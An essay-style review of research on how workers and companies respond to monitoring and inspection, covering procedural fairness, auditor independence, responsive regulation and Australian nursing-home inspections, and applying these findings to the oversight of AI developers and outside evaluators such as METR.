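Some employers let staff decide when or how they are monitored, for example by letting them pause a recording or choose which calls a supervisor will assess. This kind of control has a correlation of 0.26 with perceived fairness, the largest fairness figure in the table. Among the half of a workforce with more control, about 58 people in 100 would rate the monitoring above the midpoint for fairness, compared with 50 if control and fairness were unrelated.

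The result is also fairly consistent across settings. Ravid and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between 0.05 and 0.47, so control rarely seems to make monitoring feel less fair. But they had only three studies for job satisfaction, where the 80% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.33.

Control also affects how well people work. *The role of participation and control in the effects of computer monitoring* (Douthitt and Aiello, 2001) reports a laboratory study in which people did complex computer tasks with no monitoring, monitoring they could not control, or monitoring they could control. Monitored people performed worse unless they had control, and control fully protected the performance of those who had been good at the task to begin with. People who can switch off monitoring during a hard step have less to be nervous about.

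Workers' control over when they are monitored is weak evidence for the fairness explanation, because it also reduces the burden when monitoring is most unpleasant. It is also the riskiest feature for a monitor to grant without limits. For example, a shop trying to catch theft can hardly let staff choose when the cameras run.

### Transparency and explanation

Transparency is a better test of fairness, because employers can tell workers about a camera without removing it. In Ravid's preprint, more transparent monitoring was associated with better attitudes and higher ratings for fairness. The correlation with job satisfaction was stronger, at 0.38, but it comes from four studies and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

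The effect of transparency on perceived fairness varies more than the effect of control. Its 80% range runs from −0.08 to 0.53, which implies that in roughly one setting in six, greater transparency is associated with monitoring that seems less fair. That could happen if the employer discloses something worse than people had assumed. People under transparent monitoring also did not clearly feel that it invaded their privacy less. The correlation was −0.08, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.03.

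Call-centre representatives who had received an explanation of the monitoring were more likely to feel that their managers communicated fairly. The correlation was 0.40, so most of the variation in perceived fairness was not associated with whether they had received an explanation. The questions on the two topics sound alike, but the researchers checked for overlap and found that the answers formed two distinct groups. Representatives who thought the communication was fair also trusted their managers more, and those who trusted their managers tended to do better work.

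Self-interest could also partly explain why workers think better of monitoring when it is transparent. A clerk who learns that the company counts keystrokes but doesn't read emails knows what to worry about. Employers who explain their monitoring are also likely to be considerate in other ways, so survey researchers can easily mistake the effect of a good manager for the effect of the explanation. Still, workers give up as much data when the monitoring is transparent, so it is hard to attribute their better opinion of it to a lighter burden alone.

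### Being heard and having influence

Giving staff a voice can mean letting them change the monitoring or only letting them talk about it. Thibaut and Walker favoured the explanation that people value a voice because it gives them some control over the result. Tyler and Lind's account of standing supports another explanation, that speaking and being taken seriously is satisfying in itself.

*Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* tried to separate the effects of voice and control by surveying 157 production workers about how their organisation set budgets. Having a voice made the process seem fairer to workers because it gave them control. The survey did not confirm that voice had any value apart from that control. A sample of 157 could easily miss a small effect, and budgets are less personal than surveillance, but the result suggests that real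 influence matters more than a sympathetic hearing.

In Douthitt and Aiello's laboratory study, participants with more voice thought the procedure fairer, and monitored participants were more satisfied with a lot of voice than with little. Voice did not stop monitoring from harming their performance, but control over the monitoring did.

Consultation can also be a pretence. Suppose a company asks workers to comment on a plan to film its packing area, receives 40 objections and installs the cameras exactly as planned. Workers who wanted influence have wasted their time, and those who cared about their standing have learned that the company only pretended to be interested in their views, which may offend them more than not being asked. Fewer of them will comment next time, so the company will lose a source of information about problems with its cameras.

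However, an empty consultation may work well until workers find out that it was empty. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because people who care about voice and respect are open to manipulation. An institution can offer them a courteous hearing instead of a better decision. It is unknown how long the benefit would last in a workplace, since there are no long-term studies of electronic monitoring, according to Siegel and colleagues. Workers could tell sooner whether a consultation was genuine if the employer listed the objections it had received and said which ones had changed the plan.

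German works councils are elected bodies that must be involved when a company introduces a monitoring system, and they can block some changes. Siegel and colleagues expected staff with an influential council to report less monitoring and suffer less from it, but found neither. Staff who credited their council with more influence worked in organisations where people reported more monitoring practices. The average number of practices was about the same in organisations with a council (5.8) and without one (5.6).

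Heavy monitoring may prompt a council to become active, and an active council may make staff notice practices they would otherwise miss. Workers in organisations with a council were also more inclined to think the monitoring was for control, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 2.1 elsewhere. Siegel and colleagues suggest that councils give staff a more realistic picture of new technology than managers do. Real representation can therefore protect workers better while also making them more suspicious.

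The German survey also asked whether supervisors encouraged staff to share ideas and opinions. Workers with such supervisors were much more satisfied (a correlation of 0.56), but the link between monitoring and stress was no weaker among them. The question was about supervisors in general, not whether workers had a say in the monitoring itself, so the result doesn't contradict Alge's experiment. It does suggest that regulators should not expect a friendly manner to make a reporting rule feel less burdensome.

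### Adding context and correcting errors

Researchers have given much less attention to Leventhal's rule of correctability in workplace monitoring. Ravid and colleagues used a classification with no category for appeals, so their preprint gives no average effect for appeals. The closest recent evidence concerns people who do small online jobs for many clients while software monitors them.

Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers in three waves for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*. Workers who felt more surveillance by algorithms had less trust, thought they were treated less fairly and worried more about privacy. Those judgements were related to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. *Algorithmic Control and Gig Workers*, a survey of 621 Uber drivers, also found that drivers' judgements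 about autonomy, fairness and privacy were central to how they responded to the app's control.

The crowdwork survey looked in particular at decontextualisation, the sense that the software ignores the circumstances that explain a person's data. Suppose a crowdworker is paid to label photographs, and the page with the instructions takes ten minutes to load. The software logs ten idle minutes, whereas a supervisor in the same room would have seen her waiting. Surveillance did more damage to workers' trust and sense of fairness when they felt it ignored context in this way.

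Decontextualised data also did less to raise workers' worries about privacy. Van Zoonen and colleagues treat this as a separate effect of decontextualisation. It may occur because data without context reveals less about a person. The crowdworker can explain her idle minutes only by telling the client more, perhaps by sharing a recording of her screen. A procedure that lets people correct errors may therefore require them to accept more surveillance.

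AI developers would face the same trade-off with more at stake. If a monitor flags an unusual burst of computing at Marram, the hypothetical developer, the company may be able to clear itself only by revealing what it was training. If that would expose a trade secret, Marram may decide not to appeal, even if the appeal process is formally fair.

### Do people obey monitoring that seems fair?

Monitoring that seems fairer is not necessarily less stressful. Ravid and colleagues found no feature that removed the stress of monitoring. Even when monitoring was for administration or safety, its average correlation with stress was 0.16, though with only four studies, the interval around that average just includes zero. Only two studies measured transparency and stress, too few for an average, and no study of monitoring for employee development had measured stress.

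There is even less evidence about conduct. The preprint has no results on how any feature affects rule-breaking. It reports that more invasive monitoring went with worse performance (−0.22), but the interval from six studies runs from −0.42 to −0.01. Transparency had no clear effect on performance. The crowdwork survey measured intentions, which are closer to conduct than opinions are, but people don't always act on them. The experiment by Thiel's team, in which fair treatment reduced cheating, is one of the few to record what monitored people did.

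Research on the police and courts has gone further in comparing attitudes with obedience, and it finds a wide gap between them. MacCoun describes a California survey in which Tyler and Yuen Huo used standardised path coefficients. These give the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. For people's acceptance of a decision by the police or a court, the coefficient was 0.46 for trust in the authority and 0.32 for fair treatment. For a direct measure of compliance, the figures were only 0.12 and 0.06. The gap is harder to see in some other studies because they use "compliance" to mean an attitude of acceptance.

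Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear, which can make people comply whatever they think of the authority. The deterrence model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a warehouse requires its 100 workers to log every break, which costs each of them $30 a week in lost pay. The expected penalty for not logging is $25, so workers comply only if their own willingness is worth at least $5. Seventy are above $5, eight are between $2 and $5, and 22 are below $2. The employer then starts explaining the rule and hearing complaints, which raises everyone's willingness by $3. All 100 workers now think better of the rule, but only the eight in the middle start logging their breaks as a result.

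Other legal research finds a stronger connection. Tyler interviewed the same people in Chicago more than once, and their early views of the police and courts predicted their later obedience to the law better than their early obedience predicted their later views. In a study of domestic violence in Milwaukee, whether suspects thought the police had treated them unfairly predicted further violence better than whether the police had arrested them. *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2018), a bibliography, summarises a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance all correlated with one another, though the results varied greatly. Most of this work is correlational, so the explanation may be that law-abiding people have more pleasant dealings with the police.

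The clearest effect of perceived fairness on behavior is on whether people fight a decision. In civil cases in nine US states, people could accept the award after compulsory arbitration or demand a new trial. Their choice depended more on how fair they thought the hearing was (coefficient 0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20). Lind and colleagues also interviewed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. How the employer treated them during the dismissal was the best predictor of whether they sued, ahead of how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal.

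Suing an employer is closer to political opposition than to evasion, so fair procedures may do more to prevent lawsuits and lobbying than secret rule-breaking. If the same is true of AI developers, a regulator that consults them and explains its demands could face fewer court challenges but still couldn't be sure that they report their worst test results. The difference may partly reflect how each behavior is measured, however. Lawsuits leave a public record, while researchers usually have to ask people whether they have broken a rule, and the least honest people are the most likely to deny it.

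## Does it matter who does the watching?

People may care who monitors them, as well as whether the monitor explains the rules, limits their scope and listens to objections. Marram, the hypothetical developer, might accept a monthly check of its computing logs by software but refuse the same check by an official who used to work for a competitor. It might instead prefer the official if it thought the software would misread an unusual month.

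### Software or a person

Two research teams have tested whether people would rather have software or a person monitor them, and their results point in opposite directions.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found more resistance to monitoring by software than to monitoring by people. In the first of its four experiments, 107 Americans each recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They then rated how much they had wanted to complain, game the system, avoid it or move to another organisation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.54 for AI and 2.93 for a person. Participants also remembered feeling less free when AI monitored them.

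In the next two experiments, students believed they were being monitored live. They met on Zoom and thought up ideas for a theme park, first in groups and then alone. Three minutes into the group task, they received a message saying they weren't producing enough. In some sessions it came from a research assistant, and in others from an account called "AI Technology Feed", which the researchers had set up. Of the students who thought AI was watching, 31% later criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those who had the assistant. Students in the AI sessions also came up with fewer ideas when working alone, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4 in the assistant sessions.

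That comparison was flawed because the assistant spoke to the students and left the room between visits, while the AI account sent text and stayed throughout. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, and this time both monitors sent the same written messages and spent the same time in the room. The students under "AI" again had fewer ideas on average (6.2 against 7.7), but far fewer people complained than before. Seven of the 60 students under "AI" criticised the monitoring, and none of the 57 under the assistant did.

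Schlund and Zitek think people expect software to ignore context, so they feel they must behave in a narrow, easily readable way. The evidence for this is mixed. Students who felt less free were more likely to criticise the monitoring, but feeling less free didn't explain why they had fewer ideas. They may have had fewer because the AI account distracted them.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with about 3,500 people and found that people accepted tracking more readily when software, rather than a person, analysed the data. In one experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a practice test and text them advice. Nearly 80% chose the version in which software analysed the data over the one in which a company analyst did. In another, 215 business students considered two job offers that differed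 only in whether software or a person analysed data from a badge recording their social interactions. They were more likely to accept the job with the software (3.54 out of 7, against 2.66), and this difference was associated with less worry about what other people would think of them.

Participants liked being tracked by software slightly more than being tracked by a person, but much less than not being tracked at all. In a fourth experiment, Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,063 people to imagine a job with or without a tracking badge. Without a badge, 82% liked their situation. With one, 47% did when software analysed the data, and about 41% did when a person analysed it, whether that person was a colleague or a stranger.

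### To judge or to inform

The two sets of results might differ because the monitoring served different purposes. Software that gives people private advice spares them embarrassment, whereas software that evaluates their performance may make mistakes they can't argue against. Each team ran an experiment that varied both who or what did the monitoring and its purpose. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine a call-centre job, and Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed adults to imagine wearing the badge. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

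| Use of the data | Question | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | Would you think of quitting? (Schlund and Zitek) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker develop | Would you think of quitting? (Schlund and Zitek) | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| For business and personnel decisions | Would you accept the tracking? (Raveendhran and Fast) | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| For the worker's own development only | Would you accept the tracking? (Raveendhran and Fast) | 3.28 | 2.81 |

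Schlund and Zitek's results fit this account. People were somewhat more inclined to quit when software evaluated them than when a person did, though chance could explain the gap, and it disappeared when the evaluation was meant to help them develop. For people evaluated by software, changing the purpose affected their inclination to quit about three times as much as replacing the software with a person would have.

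But Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred to be monitored by software even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions, so the purpose of the monitoring can't be the whole explanation.

How tasks are divided between software and people may also matter. In the badge scenario, software analyses the data but "your company" makes the decisions, whereas in the call centre the software also evaluates. People may be content for a machine to watch them as long as a person judges them, though neither team set out to test that combination. Raveendhran and Fast warn that employees who accept automated tracking may still object to automated personnel decisions.

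The human monitors also played different roles. The analyst in the test app looked at data that software had already collected, so choosing the human version meant letting one more party see it. In the Zoom experiments, the assistant replaced the AI instead of joining it. Some of the preference for software may therefore be a preference for fewer watchers, which the cost-based explanation of compliance would predict.

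Nearly all of these people were imagining a job or doing a short task with little at stake, and both teams did their research before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Companies also have secrets to protect, and an inspector who reads Marram's training logs could remember a secret and later join a rival. Software that reports only whether a total is above a limit would reveal much less. But Marram would probably want a person to hear its explanation before the state imposed a penalty.

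### Protection from a worse monitor

The experiments mostly compared one monitor with another, or with none. In practice, people may already have a monitor they can't get rid of. *Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* (Hood, Hood and Garrett, 2026) studied a US police department whose officers wore body cameras while members of the public filmed them on their phones. The officers found the department's cameras unreasonably intrusive, but also saw them as protection against the public's cameras.

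Suppose a passer-by films the last 20 seconds of an arrest and puts the clip online. The officer's own camera has recorded the five minutes before the clip begins, which may show why she used force. Her footage could mainly get her into trouble if nobody else were filming, but when somebody else is, it can also help her defend herself.

Hood and colleagues report that the officers dealt with their mixed feelings by coming to think of the technology separately from the department's policies on it, which let them use the cameras for their own purposes. As they did, they began to see the whole monitoring system as legitimate oversight. Self-interest seems to have come first and helped produce this sense of legitimacy, so the two explanations of compliance can both be true.

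A monitored party may welcome one monitor as protection against a worse one. An AI developer that expects leaks, lawsuits and hostile news coverage might value an evaluator who sees the full record and can vouch for it. But the developer would have less reason to cooperate if the outside threat faded or the evaluator's record began to support the accusers.

This qualitative study of one department can show how officers explained their change of mind, but not how common or large the change is. It did not include a similar department without public filming for comparison, so the officers might have got used to the cameras anyway. Police work is also unusually easy for strangers to film, whereas a training run can't be filmed from outside an AI laboratory.

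### Auditors who depend on the audited

A monitor can be popular with those it monitors because it does its job badly. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

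They first showed that the existing audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. At those rates, auditors would pass 93 of every 100 plants. Even if all seven failures were genuine, 52 of the 93 would be over the limit. That is 56%, only slightly below the 59% for all plants, so a regulator who already knew the overall rate would learn little from a pass.

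The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team remeasured a sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants, now facing truthful reports, cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

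A small change to the deterrence model shows why auditors lied. An honest report of a violation may lose the auditor a client. If q is the chance of that and V is the value of the client's future business, the auditor will report honestly when

qV ≤ pF + m

As before, pF is the expected penalty, here for a false report, and m is the auditor's willingness to be honest. Suppose the client's future business is worth $3,000 and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing it, so honesty costs the auditor $1,500 on average. If lying carries a 5% chance of a $10,000 penalty, pF is $500. If m is $400, the two add up to $900, which is less than $1,500, so the auditor lies.

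If the regulator assigns auditors at random, the plant can't drop one who reports a violation. Honesty then costs the auditor nothing, so the auditor tells the truth. If the plant still chooses its auditor but checks raise the chance of detection to 20%, the right-hand side rises to $2,400 and the auditor also tells the truth. Either reform would be enough in this example, but Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

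The old audits presumably suited the factories, since they were cheap and rarely led to trouble. A regulator who judged the system by how readily companies accepted it would have thought it a success.

### The dispute over AI evaluators

AI developers also rely on outside testers, and in 2026 a dispute broke out over whether those testers are independent enough. It centres on METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do and assesses their risks. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and those companies have given it free access to models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

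*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. The evaluator METR had just investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work for METR.

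METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well placed to judge what models can do.

The two accusations seem to conflict. Friendship with AI companies would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while effective altruists worry a great deal about AI and might exaggerate its dangers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reconciles them by arguing that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. If so, the movement's money is partly industry money. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assessed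 oil companies.

Bak-Coleman shows that connections exist, but not that they biased any findings. He says perception matters as well as influence, however, and he can quote METR's own policy in support. Under that policy, staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. METR could pass that test with AI researchers, who know how small the field is, but fail it with the general public.

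Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He says the standard's employment rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

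That last objection applies even if every donor is beyond reproach. In Gujarat the auditors depended on their clients for fees. An evaluator that takes no fees still needs access to the model, so V in the formula becomes the value of future access. Because METR relies on donations, it avoids one of the pressures the Gujarat auditors faced, but it still faces the other because the company decides whom to let in.

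In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. He says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

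Gyges is right that access on a company's terms is a weak basis for oversight, though it isn't worthless. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators after a critical report, the expulsion would be news. The threat of expulsion is more useful to a company than expulsion itself, because an evaluator can soften a finding to keep access without anyone outside noticing.

### Testing inside the government

A government can give its testers a legal right of entry and pay them from taxes, which would deal with both fees and access. The US government has a small testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose position is uncertain. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capability, and has a part in the administration's framework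 for testing them before release.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press report, raised doubts about the centre's political independence. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

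A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information about a more formal change. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which is a plausible and ordinary bureaucratic reason. Both stories rely on unnamed officials, and neither reports that anyone changed a finding.

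The centre has few defences against political pressure. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with the government's car-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test results. As long as the centre's results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has affected them.

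Political control could worry developers as well as the industry's critics. An administration could soften a test result for a company it likes, or delay a model release by one it dislikes. Even so, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may think a competent federal tester would help it, or that a weak one poses little threat.

### Competence and two kinds of independence

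Critics of evaluators want them to be competent, independent of the industry and independent of politics. Meeting one of these demands can make another harder to meet, and different people tend to make them. The public has the most reason to insist on independence from the industry. A developer would welcome a monitor that understands its models and takes no orders from politicians, but like the factories in Gujarat, it has no obvious reason to want one that is independent of the industry.

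Suppose 200 people are able to judge whether a developer's training process is safe, and 150 of them have worked for a leading AI company in the past three years. A rule barring recent employees from oversight work would leave 50 people to cover every developer. If the rule also excluded anyone with a spouse or close friend in the industry, it might leave 20. A government agency could hire some of them, but it would have to compete with the industry's salaries and might lose them when the administration changed.

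Changing who pays evaluators does not guarantee their independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. This resembles the common pool in Gujarat. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, start the fund. The Forum describes outside assessment as a way to confirm companies' safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". Evaluators paid from the fund would no longer fear offending a single developer, but they could still be reluctant to offend the industry as a whole.

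The Gujarat study suggests that auditors can be made more independent without losing much competence. Duflo and colleagues worked with auditors already in the business, many of whom presumably knew the factories well. They changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. A regulator could likewise let former AI laboratory staff evaluate models, but assign them to companies itself, guarantee their access by law and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

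Repeating the tests would be the hardest part to copy. Two competent teams measuring dust from the same chimney should get nearly the same number, so a large difference is evidence of cheating or carelessness. AI evaluation has few measurements that reliable. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the science. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses vary. If the second team finds a danger that the first one missed, the first team may have been protecting the company, or the model may have responded differently the second time.

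## Do companies respond to inspection as workers respond to monitoring?

Independent evaluators and repeat tests would give a regulator better information about AI developers, but developers would still choose how to respond. Most research on reactions to monitoring is about individuals, such as call-centre staff, students and police officers, and companies may react differently.

### What separates a company from a worker

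Besides using lawyers and lobbyists, Marram, the hypothetical developer, could move some of its work to another country to escape a rule. Its shareholders want profit, and its competitors gain if it complies and they don't. A manager who thinks a safety test is reasonable may still cut it short because a rival is about to release a model.

Companies that resent a penalty can also shift the harm to other people. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the head of a nursing-home trade association in one US state. He said that owners who thought a fine was unfair would take the money from the patients' food or medical supplies and blame the regulator. An AI developer could likewise take a fine out of its safety team's budget.

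Companies also learn from one another's punishments. The American Economic Association reports that research in its journal found that when a regulator publicised one company's violations, similar companies nearby improved more than if the regulator had targeted them directly.

However, the people who run a company may care about more than profit. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on years of interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Managers often agreed to expensive changes even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, saying that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. Managers have an obvious motive to sound responsible in front of a researcher, but two nursing homes with otherwise low standards also kept caring for residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss to the homes.

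People inside a company also disagree. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety managers who privately showed an inspector a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and asked the inspector to insist that it be fixed. In all but a few nursing home inspections, someone on the staff gave the inspector a tip. Friendly inspectors heard more of these secrets than those who acted like police, so a regulator may need the staff's goodwill to find out whom to punish.

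Fairness probably matters most to the people who meet the regulator. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues gave professionals hypothetical scenarios of corporate offending. Fair procedure and legitimacy mattered only when the managers dealt directly with regulators. An inspector's courtesy might influence a safety manager who spends a week with the inspector, but not a director who sees only the fines in the accounts. There are few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could know most of the relevant managers personally, though those managers might not be the ones who set release dates.

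### Persuasion first, penalties later

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation holds that a regulator should start with persuasion, become tougher when a company abuses its trust, and relax again when the company reforms. In the deterrence model, persuasion protects the company's own willingness to comply, and the prospect of tougher enforcement creates the expected penalty.

Part of the argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz treated regulation as a repeated game in which the regulator plays "tit for tat", cooperating at first and then copying whatever the company did last time. The table illustrates why this can work, using invented figures for Marram's costs over one year.

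| | Regulator persuades | Regulator is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Marram complies | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Marram evades | $100,000 | $450,000 |

In any single year, evading costs Marram less than complying, whatever the regulator does. But if Marram evades every year, it pays $100,000 in the first year and $450,000 in each later one. Over three years that comes to $1 million, compared with $900,000 for complying throughout. Evading once and then complying also costs more than complying throughout, because Marram saves $200,000 in the first year but spends an extra $300,000 under tough enforcement in the second.

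But if the two sides will meet only once, Marram would evade, because it would never face the tougher treatment. A developer that expects this year's model to decide the race may reason the same way, even if the regulator plans to return every year. Tit for tat also works only if the regulator detects the evasion.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued for beginning with persuasion because a manager who takes pride in caring for patients may feel insulted by an inspector who assumes she cares only about money. A whole industry that feels this way may organise to resist. But if a regulator never punishes, honest companies see dishonest ones profit. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War. He reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey only if the government credibly threatened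 the 5%. These were his impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that companies can see punishment of their competitors as part of fair treatment.

To escalate, a regulator needs penalties of different sizes. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange them in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. A regulator whose only power is to close a business will rarely dare to use it. Suppose closure would cost Marram $1 billion, but Marram sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the regulator would order it over a late report. The expected penalty is $100,000. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the size, but if the regulator would impose it three times in ten, its expected cost is $300,000.

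The theory also holds that regulators with severe powers will seldom have to use them. Among 96 Australian agencies, Ayres and Braithwaite identify a group they call "benign big guns", which could take over banks or shut down broadcasters but hardly ever did. They admit they can't tell from the data whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency may leave its powers unused because everyone obeys, or because the industry has captured it. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that an authority must be legitimate and serious about what the public wants if it hopes to rely mostly on persuasion.

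### Five attitudes to a regulator

Companies that obey the same rule can have very different attitudes to the regulator. Valerie Braithwaite, a psychologist, calls these attitudes motivational postures. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, explain them by imagining a regulator who tells a nursing home to jump over a bar:

- **Commitment:** the home shares the regulator's goal and jumps as high as it can.
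- **Capitulation:** it gives in and jumps just high enough to clear the bar.
- **Resistance:** it says the regulator has no right to ask and argues for a different bar.
- **Disengagement:** it has stopped caring what the regulator thinks and ignores the request.
- **Game-playing:** its lawyers argue that the bar is really lower, and that the home may soon change its licence so that the rule no longer applies.

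Commitment roughly matches willing compliance, and capitulation roughly matches grudging compliance. Resistance can grow into political opposition, and game-playing is close to evasion. A company may adopt several of these postures at once. American nursing homes employed nurses who specialised in filling in the government's data forms to the home's advantage, while other nurses in the same home were devoted to the patients.

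A regulator can easily mistake people who have only given in to its rules for people who are committed to them. In one badly run American care home, inspectors required written goals for each resident's care. The staff complied by choosing goals that were easy to meet, such as a resident keeping food out of her purse on some days of the week. Braithwaite and colleagues call this ritualism, which means following a procedure but forgetting its purpose. An AI developer could do the same by filling a safety plan with targets it already meets.

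Open argument with inspectors may be a better sign than silence. Resisters who found that inspectors listened, and sometimes admitted mistakes, often became more cooperative. Drawing on Valerie Braithwaite's research, much of it on taxpayers, Braithwaite and colleagues report that fair treatment and trust improved later compliance among resisters but not among the disengaged, who responded mainly to a regulator they believed was able and willing to shut them down. Large American chains taped their managers' meetings with inspectors to discourage the managers from arguing, so a lack of complaints from those chains did not show that they were content.

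### The Australian nursing homes

The most direct evidence on whether fair inspectors get better results from companies comes from Australia. In 1987 the national government took over nursing-home inspection from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Teams visited each home for an average of six and a half hours, rated it on every standard and discussed the ratings with its managers. Researchers interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 homes and obtained ratings from a second inspection of 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. With two sets of ratings, they could examine whether compliance had changed, which most workplace surveys can't do.

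*Trust and Compliance* (John Braithwaite, 1994) reports that nursing homes improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors showed more distrust towards homes that seemed at risk of giving poor care. Some of those homes may have done badly later because they were already in trouble, and the distrust may have been a symptom of that.

A companion study, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994), found that nursing homes' compliance improved after visits by teams who believed in criticising bad care while respecting the people responsible. Compliance fell after visits by teams inclined to treat offenders as bad people. Tolerant teams got results in between, so inspectors needed to say what was wrong as well as be nice. The style of criticism made no difference where the home and the team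 did not depend on each other.

These results are based on the inspectors' accounts of their own attitudes, so a resentful manager's memory could not have produced them. *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice* (Harris, 2006) calls the study probably the strongest support for the theory at that time. Later tests, mostly on children and individual offenders, had mixed results. In one telephone survey, people who had experienced respectful disapproval were no less likely than others to expect to break the law.

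Makkai and Braithwaite's 1996 paper tested fairness more broadly. Directors said whether inspectors were consistent and impartial, respected their rights, listened to them and corrected mistakes. Their combined fairness score correlated at 0.54 with satisfaction with the inspection programme, but it did not reliably predict whether the home improved. Each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale went with a gain of 0.15 standards out of 31, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so a modest benefit is still possible.

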